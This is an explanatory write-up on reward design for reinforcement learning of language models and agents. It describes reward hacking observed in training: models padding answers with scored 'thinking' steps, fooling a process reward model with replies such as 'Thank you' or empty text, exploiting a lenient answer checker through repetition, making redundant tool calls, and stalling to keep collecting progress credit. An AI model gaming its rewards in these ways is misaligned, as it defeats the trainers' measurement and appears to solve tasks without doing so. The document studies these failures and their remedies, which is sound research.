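*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that could raise their total reward by repeating unnecessary steps, and tests two remedies. One caps the scores so that most steps earn 0 and only poor ones lose points. The other uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward, so the total can't keep growing with the length of the answer. Both limited the reward for artificially repetitive solutions.

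Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that training a model on summed scores could make it worse. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The model had learned to write introductory thinking without solving the problem.

To remedy this, they judged an answer by its worst step. The table shows the effect on an invented wrong answer. In the third column, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, without discounting.

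| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Thinking | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2. Thinking | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| 3. Thinking | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 4. Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 5. Wrong conclusion | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, training makes the first two steps more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so the model drifts toward thinking without attempting a solution. If the reward is the worst step's score, training penalizes the wrong calculation and every step that led to it, and extra steps with good scores add nothing to the reward.

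This version reached an average of 49.3 on the benchmarks, about the same as training on checked final answers (48.3). Training with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. But around step 270 the model began to get high scores from the process reward model in another way, by replying "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Process reward models of this type process text from left to right, so their scores can't reflect whether a solution will follow.

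The empty replies came from a wrong estimate, so changing how the scores were combined could only delay them. Cheng and colleagues got better results by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems. Training then stayed stable, and the average rose to 53.3.

In a run that gave the step scores twice their usual weight, the answer checker wrongly accepted some long, highly repetitive answers. The model learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

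### Tool calls that cost nothing

Agents can also repeat themselves when repetition earns no reward, as long as it isn't penalized. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained language models to answer chemistry questions by calling tools such as calculators and databases. One version of the reward gave partial credit for the correct calls in an episode and did not penalize extra ones.

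The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the agent made several times as many. About half of its calls (49.6%) were repeats, and 97% of episodes ended without an answer. Each correct call was scored accurately, and repeating it earned no further credit. But every additional call gave the agent another chance to make a correct one, and there was no penalty for extra calls or for running out of time.

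Dariani and colleagues fixed this by rewarding precision, the share of the agent's calls that were correct, as well as the share of the needed calls that it made. They combined the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (calls made + calls needed)

An agent scores 1 if it makes exactly the three calls it needs, and 6/12, or 0.5, if it makes nine calls that include those three. Repeated calls must count toward the total, or the agent could still repeat calls without lowering its score. With a precision term in the reward, the agent's F1 score for choosing tools rose from 32.82% to 95.38%.

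*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) directly penalises padding in agents that work through a computer's command line. Its rules subtract points for running the same command three times in a row, for commands that only wait or print fixed text, and for any turn except the last in which the agent reasons but does nothing. The rules never add points, to keep agents from exploiting them.

### Holding evidence and finishing the task

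An agent can also stall because it repeatedly earns credit for the same achievement. In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to inspect images, save what they found and use it later to answer a question. A program checked each subgoal against known evidence and counted it only after the agent had completed everything that subgoal depended on.

They compared two ways of rewarding this progress. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals and allows 20 actions, and an agent completes the first subgoal with its third action and no others. Rewarding the change in progress gives it 0.2 once. Rewarding its total progress after every action gives it 0.2 eighteen times, from the third action to the last, or 3.6 in all. Under this second method, an agent with four subgoals complete and ten actions left could earn 8 more by waiting, but only 1 by answering correctly if that ended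 the trial.

In the experiment, rewarding the change in estimated progress raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points, or 16 of 500 tasks. That is a small gain for removing such a large incentive to wait. The trials allowed a fixed number of actions, and agents that later finished also received some of the benefit of holding evidence.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, also measured progress exactly, but kept some of the credit for it in the final score. Their agents do long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a shop's database from damaged files. The researchers generate the correct database first and then damage the files, so a program can compare the agent's work with a hidden answer key after every turn. They accept a task only if 14 attempts to cheat its progress score all earn zero.

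An agent's total reward is

R = (1 if it passes) + 0.25 × final progress

As in potential-based shaping, an agent gains nothing by undoing work and repeating it. But strict shaping would also cancel the credit for final progress, so every failed attempt would score the same. Hu and colleagues kept this credit because GRPO, like selection in evolution, learns only from differences in score within a group of attempts. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, 66% of groups of eight contain no success. With credit for final progress, GRPO can still favour the failed attempts that got furthest.

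The model trained from Qwen3.8-27B solved 28% of a set of computing and mathematics tasks at least once in five attempts, a relative improvement of 65%. Its training used new tasks as well as a new reward, so this result doesn't show how much the progress credit contributed.

Keeping the credit also changes the objective. An attempt that passes scores 1.25 and one that fails scores at most 0.25, but an agent that never passes can still average more than one that sometimes does. An agent that reliably does 80% of the work and never passes averages 0.2. A riskier agent that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125. It would have to pass more than 16% of the time to have the higher average.
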